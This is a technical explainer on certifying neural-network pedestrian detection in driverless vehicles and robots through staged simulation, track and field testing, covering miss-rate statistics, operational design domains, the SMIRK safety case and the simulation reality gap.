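# Certifying learned perception in safety-critical robots through staged testing

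## Why learned perception is tested in stages

Learned perception is software, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data into a list of detected objects with their positions and classes. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing rules. Driverless cars, farm machines, factory robots, trains and drones increasingly depend on it to find people and obstacles in their way. To certify such a machine, developers and regulators test it in simulation, then on tracks or in weather chambers, then in real operation, and they treat success in each setting as grounds for moving to the next.

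A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows what the software has to do. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) near a school when a student got out of a queuing car and crossed quickly in front of it. The taxi braked, struck her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost at once. She reported minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives this sequence from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports Waymo's account that the taxi had slowed to 6 mph at contact. Waymo also cites a model in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

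A chain of measurements and calculations connects the student's first step into view to the car's braking. Cameras record the scene many times a second as a grid of brightness and colour values. Radar sends out radio waves and derives distance and closing speed from the echoes. Lidar, which many driverless vehicles also carry, times the return of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points. According to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*, this car has radar units on the bumpers, on the hood and near the taillights, and two camera systems on top. A neural network multiplies and adds such numbers through many layers, using weights set in training, and outputs boxes, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Other software links the boxes from one frame to the next, predicts where the person is going and applies the brake if that path crosses the car's.

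The timing of a detection matters as much as its correctness. At 17 mph a car covers 7.6 metres a second. If hard braking slows it by 7 metres per second every second, it stops in about 4.1 metres, and each tenth of a second of delay in detection adds another 0.76 metres. Misses are therefore best counted by encounter, meaning one occasion on which the machine meets an object it must detect, from first possible sight to passing or stopping. The miss rate is the share of encounters in which the software fails to detect the object in time to act. The Santa Monica collision may not have been a miss, because the network could have detected the student in the first frame that showed her and the car could still have lacked the room to stop. An investigator cannot tell from the speed and point of impact alone, and also needs to know when the network first detected her.

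### Who certifies, and what the certificate rests on

Certification is a formal statement that a product meets stated requirements. In the European Union, a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can put it on the market. This procedure is called type approval, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies it to the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Authorities leave much of the examination to third-party test organisations called technical services. ASAM's *Homologation and the Transforming Role of Technical Services* argues that assessing an automated driving system must combine real-world testing, physical certification tests and extensive auditing.

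In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards. Tesla declared that its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, complied with all applicable federal safety standards, and began commercial service with it in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit of the process and data behind the declaration, including how far Tesla had relied on treating certain standards as inapplicable. The notice does not mention pedestrian detection. Certification covers written requirements, and writing those requirements is much of the difficulty for learned perception.

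Regulators have responded by asking for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft UN rules for automated driving, contrasts this approach with a single performance metric that has a clear pass/fail threshold. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle-standards forum has since adopted the rules. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* explains that no single validation method is sufficient under them.

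A safety case for the taxi might start from the claim that one software version stops for pedestrians on certain streets at certain speeds. Narrower claims about detection, braking and what the car does when a camera fails would support it, each with its own evidence and assumptions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically under learned control, warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the pieces depend on one another. For example, if the simulated and physical tests both took place in dry daylight, their agreement is not evidence of how the car performs in rain.

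### Why a trained network resists the usual test

Conventional safety parts are easier to test than learned perception. A light curtain, for example, is a row of infrared beams that stops a factory press when a hand breaks one of them. Its specification states the smallest object it must detect and the longest time it may take to respond. A tester pushes a rod of that size through the beams and measures the delay, and the same tester or another laboratory can repeat the test later. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) observe in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* that this conventional, "static" testing is tractable because the target performance is specified in advance.

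ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, makes a related assumption. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) describes the standard as assigning requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list. A relay, for example, can stick open or closed. When a network overlooks a pedestrian in glare, every part works as built, and the hazard comes from the function itself. A separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses hazards of that kind but does not supply a list of the network's possible failures. No line of code in the network defines a person. The network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of weights learned from training images, and a modest change in the input can alter the output in ways that inspecting the weights does not reveal.

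Ghalan and colleagues examined what this does to a test programme, using small steering networks in the CARLA driving simulator. On each of two roads they trained one network on clear images alone and another on clear, fog, night and low-sun images. At each camera position they rendered a clear view and the same view under a disturbance, then defined every blend between them:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_disturbed − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

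A driving test samples only the ends of this line. The researchers used bound propagation, which takes the whole range of s through the network's weights and computes limits that the steering output must stay within. When they checked only the captured conditions, a network passed even though its worst case lay at an intermediate strength. No test programme could drive every combination of strengths, because one road had 133 camera positions, and ten strengths at each would make 10^133 of them.

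The evidence is narrow. Ghalan and colleagues call their findings between the test cases preliminary, the networks controlled steering and did not detect people, and an equal blend of a noon image and a night image only approximates dusk. The evidence is still enough to undermine the habit of testing the two extremes and assuming that everything in between is milder.

### Three settings and the gates between them

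A developer cannot test every input and so must choose how to divide the tests among the three stages, which have different trade-offs. In simulation, the computer generates the scene and often the sensor data too. A tester can simulate a child running into the road thousands of times, or repeat one encounter with only the height of the sun changed. The value of these tests depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces light, surfaces and sensors. The difference between a simulated result and the matching real one is called the reality gap.

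The controlled stage uses real sensors and brakes on a track, in a weather chamber or on a test stand, usually with dummies in place of people. Safe Home Alabama's *Advanced Test Tools for ADAS and ADS* summarises NHTSA's work on repeatable closed-course tests that need precise control of several moving actors at once. Each run takes staff, equipment and time, so this stage has far fewer runs.

In the operational stage, the robot is tested where it will actually be used. Conditions are fully realistic, but a failure can injure someone and the tester can no longer choose the weather. The amount of testing required is also a problem. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, where demonstrating an improvement at the 5 per cent significance level would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres.

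The operational stage does expose the system to events that nobody thought to script. In Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear weather on a dry road, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. According to Land Line, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A test of the network alone would not have found that failure, because it was partly a human error.

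Each stage of testing is more realistic and more dangerous than the last, but less controlled and repeatable, and it includes fewer tests. To move to the next stage, a system must meet a set of written criteria, called a gate. This order protects people because the cheap, harmless tests come before the dangerous ones, but it doesn't determine whether the results prove that the system is safe.

### Dynamic certification

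Bakirtzis and colleagues make the staged approach explicit in their proposal for dynamic certification, which also changes what the regulator approves. Each permission covers a specific use in a specific context, such as parcel delivery by drone over a suburb. The list of permitted combinations grows or shrinks as evidence comes in, and a system can move back a stage as well as forward.

In early-phase testing, designers check in the laboratory that the modules do what they should, and build a model of the system and its surroundings. In transitional testing, they put the system into difficult real or near-real conditions, under close control, to find out where it fails. Confirmatory testing is supervised use in the permitted pairs, with monitoring that relaxes as knowledge accumulates. These stages match simulation, controlled testing and operational testing only roughly. The 2022 paper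 counts high-fidelity simulation with real hardware as transitional, whereas *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) places high-fidelity simulation in the early stage and reserves the transitional stage for physical sites such as a purpose-built mock city.

In the 2022 paper's example, a drone delivers parcels in an area where a ground robot is also working. The drone loses its radio connection with probability p₁ and must then land where it is. It reconnects with probability p₂. The drone must not crash, defined as landing on the spot where the robot stands, before it reaches its goal. The designers model this as a Markov decision process, a map of states in which each action leads to the next state with some probability, and leave the values of p₁ and p₂ unspecified.

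If the designers assume that the two probabilities are equal, the best flying policy succeeds at least about 93 per cent of the time. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, the designers return to the early phase and recompute the success rate using both values. They can then use the result to set a gate, such as requiring that p₁ not exceed 0.15. A suburb may meet this requirement, but a city, where concrete weakens the signal, may first need a better radio, more signal towers or safe landing zones on rooftops.

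The example is convincing because signal loss is a single number that an engineer can measure on site. Bakirtzis and colleagues also allow a parameter to represent a perception module's error rate or reduced visibility. But the model only calculates what follows from an error rate. Somebody still has to supply the rate for every context, such as fog, and this is the hard part for a neural network.

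Both papers take drug approval as their precedent, since the US Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine for narrow uses and widens them as studies accumulate. Bakirtzis and colleagues offer this as proof that such a regime can exist, not as a procedure to copy. Developers retrain networks, however, and old results may not hold for the new version. This seems an important difference from drugs, which keep the same formula between trials.

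The 2024 paper uses the example of a drone that begins with rural flights in daylight and later earns permission to fly in populated areas or at night. The regulator can withdraw either permission. The paper acknowledges that the scheme still needs, among other things, better predictive models and standards precise enough to enforce, and warns that without them it could become just a checklist. Both papers rely on hypothetical machines, so they show that the scheme is coherent but not that it works.

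### What has to survive the next step

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives a stricter rule for the gates. A system advances only on evidence that a specific claim about it, with stated conditions, still holds as realism and exposure increase. A failure in a physical test leads to new scenarios in the simulator. The survey also tabulates what each kind of evaluation covers, and the table below gives five of its six rows, leaving out the initial work on specifications.

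| Evaluation | How the model behaves | Closed loop (output changes the next input) | Timing and integration | Physical interaction | Field exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on recorded data | direct | none | partial | none | none |
| Simulation and digital twins | direct | direct | partial | partial | none |
| Software or hardware in the loop | partial | direct | direct | partial | none |
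| Controlled physical tests | partial | direct | direct | direct | none |
| Limited pilot in real use | partial | direct | direct | direct | direct |

Coverage of the model's own behaviour, shown in the first column, is best at the top of the table, where tests are cheap and numerous, while coverage of timing, physics and field conditions improves further down. A pilot therefore does not replace the earlier simulation results, and a safety case needs both. The table reflects the survey's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the calculations of test numbers.

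Changes in light and weather strain this arrangement most because they cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Nightfall, wet asphalt, a dirty lens and a replacement camera all cause it. Moving the drone from daylight to night is a distribution shift that the regulator schedules. Dynamic certification requires evidence on "nearby" uses and contexts before a permission is widened, which assumes that people can judge which uses and contexts are near each other for a network.

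People may misjudge how strongly a disturbance will affect a network. In the experiment by Ghalan and colleagues, low sun sounded like the mildest disturbance but had the strongest effect on one of the two roads. There, the terrain shaded the whole road and the car's headlights stayed off, whereas at night they came on. The researchers also tested a standard formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's fog images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images than to the simulator's.

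Passing a simulated test can be misleading even when a network gives the same output on real and synthetic images. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, ran three driving networks on matched real and synthetic street images. For each image they searched for a small change that would shift the output by a set amount, and treated the altered pixels as a map of the evidence behind that output. Across ten image generators, agreement between outputs was at best weakly and inconsistently related to agreement between the maps. A steering network could choose the same angle for both versions of a scene but rely on lane markings in one and artefacts in the sky in the other. The maps are approximations and the study covers a single benchmark, but the risk is general. A network that is right for the wrong reason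 in simulation may not be right on the road.

A track test at noon on dry asphalt directly supports a claim about those conditions. Extending that claim to a wet street at dusk, with salt on the lens, requires a further assumption, for example that the miss rate changes gradually between the two settings and in a known direction. Staged testing is sound only if such assumptions hold, because they determine what a pass at one stage shows about light and sensor conditions that the stage did not include.

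## Specifying what must be detected and under which conditions

Before a tester can pass or fail a machine, somebody has to write down what it must detect, at what distance and in which conditions. The work starts from a hazard, meaning a way in which the machine could hurt someone. One hazard for an automated car is hitting a pedestrian because it brakes too late. The car can stop in time only if it detects the pedestrian before the gap between them shrinks to the stopping distance:

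d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, a is the deceleration under braking, and t is the delay between the person coming into view and the brakes taking hold. The first term is the distance the vehicle covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking, since a vehicle that slows steadily takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed.

A car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² travels 6.9 metres before it slows and 16.1 metres while slowing, so it needs about 23 metres to stop. A farm machine at 3 metres a second, with a delay of 0.8 seconds and gentler braking of 2 m/s², needs about 4.7 metres. For the car, "do not hit people" therefore becomes "detect a person at least 23 metres ahead", plus a margin for a person moving towards it. The delay must cover every step from camera to brake. If the software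 waits for three matching frames from a camera that takes ten a second, the wait uses 0.2 of the 0.5 seconds.

If rain halves the car's deceleration to 3 m/s², the car needs 39 metres to stop instead of 23, and the rain may also shorten the distance at which the network detects people. A single required detection distance would therefore be either too short for wet roads or needlessly strict for dry ones. The requirement must also specify the smallest object that must be detected, as the EU's rules for automated parking do with their "smallest relevant object". It must limit false detections too, because a car that brakes hard for nothing can cause a crash behind it.

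### Misses per frame and misses per encounter

A car travelling at 50 km/h takes about four seconds to go from 80 metres away from an obstacle to 23 metres away, which is its stopping distance. A camera taking ten frames a second gives the network about 40 images in that time, but developers usually report how often the network fails on single images. This per-frame miss rate can differ greatly from the miss rate per encounter.

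Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. If the errors are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If one cause, such as glare, affects all five frames together, the probability is 0.1, even though the per-frame miss rate is the same. Five frames last half a second, which is the car's entire allowance for delay. With independent errors, the network would almost certainly detect the pedestrian within the first few frames of an approach, but glare that lasts for the whole approach would leave one pedestrian in ten undetected.

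Averages also hide poor performance in dangerous conditions when most of the test encounters are easy. Suppose a test has 1,000 encounters, 980 in ordinary daylight and 20 in low sun. A system that detects every pedestrian in daylight and half of those in low sun scores 99 per cent, but the relevant figure for someone crossing in front of it in low sun is 50 per cent. Testers can reveal this difference by reporting results separately for each condition class, a named subset of the operating conditions such as "low sun, dry road".

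Even a correct count of misses treats them all alike. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) found in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that established measures report average similarity to a reference dataset and almost entirely ignore how an error would affect the car's actions. Some of the work they reviewed runs the car's planning software, or a formal model of it, on both the detected scene and the true one, then compares the resulting actions. Under this approach, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist matters only if the car would drive less cautiously around a cyclist. The score can depend on the planner, however, so testers may have to recompute it after a planner update.

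Independence also matters when developers combine sensors. Hoss and colleagues cite a target of 10 million hours between perception failures that could lead to unsafe driving, which is far too long to test directly. One proposed shortcut is to test each sensor system before combining their outputs. If two independent systems each run for 10,000 hours between failures, the combination should run for about 100 million hours. Heavy spray that degrades a camera and a lidar together would invalidate that calculation, so the amount of testing needed depends on how often such shared failures occur.

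### From hazards to data requirements

AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learning components, gives developers a documented way to use identified hazards to derive requirements for a network and its training data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, from scoping to deployment, and each stage produces part of the argument for the safety case. Engineers start by considering the whole machine. The learned component may face less strict requirements if a human supervisor or a conventional sensor would catch some errors.

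In one example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. The system-level requirement is that, when the car is 50 metres away, the perception component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. This requirement could apply to any technology, so the engineers restate it for a neural network that outputs boxes on an image. They define "correct position" to mean that no box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that encloses the whole pedestrian. They then add performance requirements, such as detecting a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and robustness requirements, such as performing as required in the full range of lighting met in operation.

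The data requirements follow from these, and Hawkins and colleagues group them under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For a vehicle that works at all hours, completeness could mean collecting images in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting. Accuracy also applies to the labels. If the network must locate a pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, labellers need a rule for which part of a half-hidden body marks the position. The developers also keep a separate set of verification data, which must not influence training.

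AMLAS does not set performance thresholds. Hawkins and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to domain experts and regulators, and their figure of 0.93 is an illustration. A developer can therefore follow every step and still be unable to justify why 93 per cent is enough.

### Writing down the operating conditions

The "range of lighting" in such a requirement comes from the operational design domain (ODD), which states the places, speeds, light, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to work. ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives road-vehicle developers a common set of attributes for writing an ODD. It sorts them into scenery (such as road types and junctions), dynamic elements (such as other traffic) and environmental conditions. The environmental attributes include wind, rain, snow and airborne particles such as fog, dust and smoke. They also include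 illumination, which covers day and night, the sun's height and direction, cloud cover and artificial light.

An ODD becomes testable only when these words are given numerical values. Hoss and colleagues describe three levels of detail, using rain as an example. "It rains" is a functional scenario, a range of rainfall in millimetres per hour makes it a logical one, and a specific value of 2 millimetres per hour makes it a concrete one that can be run. They also point out that scenario descriptions had been built around traffic and did not yet explicitly cover what affects sensors, such as surface materials that change radar reflections. Dirt or salt on the machine's lens is similarly easy to omit because it is not a feature of the road.

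Even a coarse list of conditions produces many combinations. Five kinds of light, four of weather, three road surfaces, six kinds of object and three sensor states make 5 × 4 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 1,080. Adding three speeds and three distances raises the total to 9,720, though some of these combinations cannot occur. Testing each one once would prove little. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate in a single combination is below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 independent encounters without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

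Testers therefore measure coverage, meaning how much of the list their tests include. The weakest measure requires only that each value appear at least once, so six well-chosen tests could meet it even though there are 1,080 combinations. Pairwise coverage requires every two values from different attributes to appear together in some test. That takes at least 30 tests here, because five kinds of light and six kinds of object make 30 pairs. This is still far fewer tests than covering every combination would take, and it catches failures that two conditions cause together. But light, surface and sensor state have 45 combinations, so a set of 30 tests must leave out at least 15 of them, which could easily include low sun on a wet road with a dirty lens.

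Testing every condition on the list would still leave gaps. "Low sun" includes many angles, and the steering networks that Ghalan and colleagues examined performed worst under conditions that fell between those tested. Hoss and colleagues give the same reason for doubting that a sample of scenarios can establish coverage of an ODD. They add that real surroundings change over time and contain things nobody listed. Coverage also doesn't measure how often a condition occurs or how much harm a failure there would do, so testers need estimates of both to decide which extra tests are worth running.

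### SMIRK, a worked safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS from beginning to end to SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. They published both the software and its safety case. They restricted the ODD to a single-lane rural road with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who stands, walks or runs upright. The weather is always clear, with the sun overhead and clean sensors.

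SMIRK's radar first detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds (within about 78 metres at 70 km/h), a network examines the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. It compresses and reconstructs the image, and a large reconstruction error marks the object as unfamiliar. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes this check and a final test against simple physical rules.

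The hazard analysis led the team to add the second network, an anomaly detector. They rated missing a pedestrian as a more severe hazard than unnecessary or "ghost" braking, but the driver could counter a miss by braking and could do almost nothing about ghost braking. The team therefore limited both kinds of error and trained the anomaly detector to reject objects that are not people, which in the tests were simple shapes such as cubes and cones.

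For the final check, engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images. The people in them were a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker, none of whom had appeared in the training images. The table compares the results with the requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
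| Misses per frame within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row does not support Borg and colleagues' conclusion that the complete component meets all its requirements. The specification allows more than one miss in at most 1 per cent of five-frame runs, but the team judged the result against a limit of 3 per cent. The result, 2.3 per cent, meets only the looser limit. The team took the 93 per cent in the first row from the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked for SMIRK, but they give no calculation linking it to an acceptable number of collisions.

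The anomaly detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, as intended, but misses rose from 210 to 2,972. The misses were also clustered. If errors were independent, about 0.4 per cent of five-frame runs would contain two or more misses at that per-frame rate, but the observed share was roughly six times higher. The published counts suggest a shared cause. Across all distances, the anomaly detector wrongly rejected 2,762 images of people whom the first network had correctly detected, and 2,546 of those images showed the construction worker, probably because his working clothes were too unlike anything in the training data. SMIRK also permanently treats a rejected object as an anomaly, so in use a single wrong rejection could make it miss a person for the rest of an encounter.

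Counting misses by condition class also shows that the pedestrian detector alone did poorly when a person was only partly in view at the edge of the image. It missed 16 per cent of those frames, compared with 0.18 per cent for everyone within 50 metres. Both groups had 165 misses, which suggests they were largely the same frames. These misses matter because a car has the least time to react when a person steps into view from the side.

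For tests of the whole system, Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the speed of the car. They reduced the resulting 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios, which they described as complete pairwise coverage. The coverage cannot be complete, because six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs and each scenario tests only one of them. Only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car.

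SMIRK braked at the first possible frame in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car was travelling at 16 m/s when the pedestrian ran towards it from 20 metres away. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 21 metres to stop from that speed even with no delay, so perfect detection would not have prevented the collision. Both collisions counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK brake. With a different pass criterion, such as a maximum impact speed, the team would have had to say whether the ODD should allow that situation.

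All of this applies to only one kind of light and one kind of weather. The team first gave the anomaly detector the whole image, and it showed promise at recognising nightfall and heavy fog. But it could not reject the simple shapes with that input, so they narrowed the input to the area around each detected object. The finished safety case is large, yet extending it to dusk or rain would require new data, new tests and probably another way to recognise that the car had left its ODD.

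### What the requirements still lack

Hoss and colleagues reviewed work up to autumn 2020 and concluded that the available methods could not yet demonstrate dependable perception for mass-produced cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over. They found that nobody could fully specify even the concept of a pedestrian, so testers had no complete definition to check against. The field also had no agreed language for describing scenarios and no settled way to cover an operational design domain (ODD), and many of the situations testers wanted were hard to record on real roads.

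Their third concern was reference data, the record of what was actually there, which testers use to count misses. People usually create it by labelling the car's own recordings, often with help from software. But these labels are unlikely to include a person hidden from the car's sensors. A labeller may also overlook a pedestrian in an image washed out by glare, and if the system misses that pedestrian too, the miss isn't counted. Satellite positioning equipment in a backpack gives an independent position for a test pedestrian, but it changes how the person appears to other sensors. Drones can see over parked cars, but not through trees. Hoss and colleagues found no demonstrated method that combined such sources into a full safety argument.

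Standards have since supplied parts of the framework. ISO 34503 defines the common ODD attributes, and ISO 34504 (2024) provides a way to categorise scenarios with tags. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a process for managing the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the use of synthetic edge cases, which are rare situations at the boundary of the ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, observe that PAS 8800 sets objectives but does not specify how developers should verify and quantify them. They also repeat the earlier criticism that average scores on fixed datasets hide local failures.

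Hodge and colleagues automate the search for difficult scenarios. A language model generates a scenario from the system's requirements and a description of its environment, a second model critiques it, and a simulator runs the result. The program then creates variants of the scenarios that exposed problems, or creates new ones. They report that this found more edge cases and hazards in simulation than the baseline methods did. However, their scenarios are mainly arrangements of obstacles, so the method helps find tests but does not establish what miss rate is acceptable in low sun, or how a tester could determine what was in the scene when glare has spoiled the recording.

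## The simulation stage

In a simulator, the tester knows what is in the scene because the tester put everything there. The program stores the exact position of every pedestrian, even when glare obscures the image. But the tester must show that the simulated glare is realistic.

### One simulated test, step by step

The car from the stopping-distance example is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road with a low sun ahead. It brakes at 3 m/s² and needs about 39 metres to stop. To simulate this scene, the tester first builds the road, parked cars, buildings and a pedestrian from three-dimensional shapes with surface materials. The pedestrian steps off the kerb at a scripted moment.

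The tester then sets the light and weather by choosing the height and direction of the sun, the brightness of the sky and the film of water on the road. These settings interact, since a wet road can reflect the sun towards the camera.

A sensor model then converts the light reaching the lens into the numbers that the network receives. A camera pixel collects electrons during the exposure, and a count that averages N varies randomly by about √N. Suppose the pedestrian's coat gives 800 electrons per pixel and differs from the background by 10 per cent. The difference is 80 electrons, and the noise is about 28. When the sun enters the picture, automatic exposure may cut the exposure time to an eighth. The coat then gives 100 electrons, and the difference of 10 is no larger than the noise. Lens flare, which is light scattered inside the lens, might add 100 electrons to every pixel. The difference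 stays at 10, but the noise rises to 14. A simulator that draws a bright patch over a clean image would miss most of this drop in the difference relative to the noise.

A lidar model simulates each laser pulse's path to a surface and back. If the surface is wider than the beam, the returning energy falls with the square of the distance and rises with the surface's reflectance. Fog weakens the pulse in both directions. When visibility is 100 metres, fog lets through about half the light over 23 metres, and so about a quarter over the round trip to a surface at that distance. The model compares the remaining energy with the sensor's detection threshold and should add false echoes from nearby droplets.

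The network receives the finished image or point cloud as it would receive real data, and the tracking software confirms a pedestrian after several matching frames. Suppose it does so at 45 metres without lens flare and at 30 metres with it, and the brakes take hold half a second later. The car stops about 6 metres short of the pedestrian without flare, but hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h with it. Testers apply the written pass criterion to the simulated outcome, so a simulation that left out flare would pass a car that hits the pedestrian when flare is present.

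### Replay, closed loops and real hardware

A tester can skip the modelling by replaying recorded sensor data to the network, which contains real flare, noise and spray. Replay works for any question about what happens before the car reacts, such as how far away a new version of the network first detects a pedestrian. Once the new version would make the car brake earlier than it did in the recording, the remaining frames show the scene from the wrong positions.

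In closed-loop simulation, each steering or braking command moves the simulated car, and the simulator generates the next frame from the new position. A small swerve might point the camera at the sun and make the next detection harder. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the two methods gave different results about which inputs cause failures.

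Closed-loop tests also differ in how much of the real machine they include:

| Set-up | Real parts | Simulated parts | What it adds for perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | none | driving logic and surroundings | effects of assumed detection errors |
| Software in the loop | driving software | sensors, vehicle and surroundings | the network's response to simulated data |
| Hardware in the loop | software and some hardware, such as the on-board computer | sensor inputs or surroundings | delays caused by the hardware |
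| Vehicle in the loop | a moving vehicle | some or all of the surroundings, usually with synthetic sensor data | real vehicle motion between frames |
| Mixed reality | vehicle and live sensors | added objects, such as a virtual pedestrian | real sensor noise and background light |

An on-board computer that takes a tenth of a second longer than the developer's workstation adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h, and a software-only test would not show it. As Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out, the labels for these tests do not specify exactly which parts are real, so a safety case should list the parts.

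### Three ways to produce sensor data

Game engines such as Unity draw textured surfaces quickly enough for closed-loop tests. They handle the geometry of light fairly well, including shadows, headlights and many reflections. But their designers mainly want a picture that looks convincing on a screen. The engines often add exposure, noise and flare to a finished image, regardless of how much light a real sensor would have received.

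*How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) examines the event camera, which is particularly hard to simulate realistically because it reports changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen, while a game engine produces whole frames. Detectors trained only on the CARLA simulator's version of the sensor performed poorly on real data. Detection scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose almost linearly with the share of real training data, with a slope equivalent to a gain of 0.115 from no real data to all real data. These results bear only indirectly on certification, where a network is usually trained on real data and tested on simulated data.

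Physics-based sensor models calculate the light, laser pulses or radio waves that reach the sensor, then simulate the effects of the lens and electronics. They can represent exposure, noise, weak lidar returns and multiple radar echoes, but their level of detail varies greatly. Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues, in *Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*, describe radar models of increasing detail in the Pro-SiVIC simulator. The simplest takes distances from a depth map of the scene, so it cannot reproduce a false target caused by a radar wave bouncing off a guard rail. More detailed versions trace rays and account for how strongly each object reflects them, then add scattering, absorption and the Doppler shift, and finally the sensor's signal processing.

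Physics-based models still leave out effects that their builders did not know about or could not measure, such as the reflectance of a wet coat at the laser's wavelength or a film of salt on the lens. Fog shows the cost of simplifying. The standard Koschmieder formula blends each object's colour with a uniform haze according to distance:

I = J·e^(−kd) + A·(1 − e^(−kd))

Here J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, d is the distance and k measures the density of the fog. The formula has no term for the glow that droplets create around a headlight. Gruyer and colleagues compare its output with that of a dedicated fog simulator at 20 metres' visibility, and also examine the effects of droplet size and wavelength. The choice of fog model matters for a network, since the steering networks in CARLA responded very differently to formula fog and simulator fog.

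The third approach learns the appearance of a scene from recordings. Neural rendering fits a three-dimensional model to many images of a real street and draws the street from new positions. Generative networks create new images or change the style of existing ones. Both can reproduce colours, blur and noise that nobody modelled explicitly. But neural rendering tends to keep the shadows and flare of the recording day, because the images alone do not show how much of a surface's brightness comes from its colour and how much from the sun. A generative network can turn noon into dusk, but its design does not guarantee that the flare will match the sun's new position.

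This approach can be unstable. Safaei and colleagues trained ten image generators, and for three of them the training also took account of a steering network's responses. In a separate check, all 36 images from those three failed a basic test of similarity to their targets. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues warn that even a generator that matches its recordings well may go wrong when the tested car leaves the recorded path.

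### The reality gap and its two harms

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) divides the reality gap into a perception gap, caused by inaccurate sensor data, and an actuation gap, caused by inaccurate vehicle motion. Together these produce a gap in behaviour. For object detection, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the perception gap to differences in object appearance, surroundings, sensor characteristics and scene composition, and lists lighting among the factors that strongly affect performance.

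A machine can pass in a simulator that is easier than reality and then fail on the road. If the simulator is harder than reality, or wrong in some irrelevant way, engineers spend time on faults that exist only in simulation, and may even retrain a sound network to suit the simulator.

In the 2025 experiment, both errors occurred with the same network, which steered a small model car from camera images and had learned from 50 real laps of an indoor track. With obstacles on a bend and just after it, the network left the track in all five simulated runs but in none of the five real ones. In a second room, which was not in its training data, it completed all three simulated runs but left the track in all three real ones. A fixed safety margin cannot correct a simulator that overestimates failures in some conditions and underestimates them in others.

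Tests with the car predicted real results much better when the researchers used mixed reality, adding virtual objects to the live camera image. The network then failed in none of five runs on the first course and in all three runs in the second room, exactly as in the real tests. These few runs don't establish whether simulated failures generally recur in reality.

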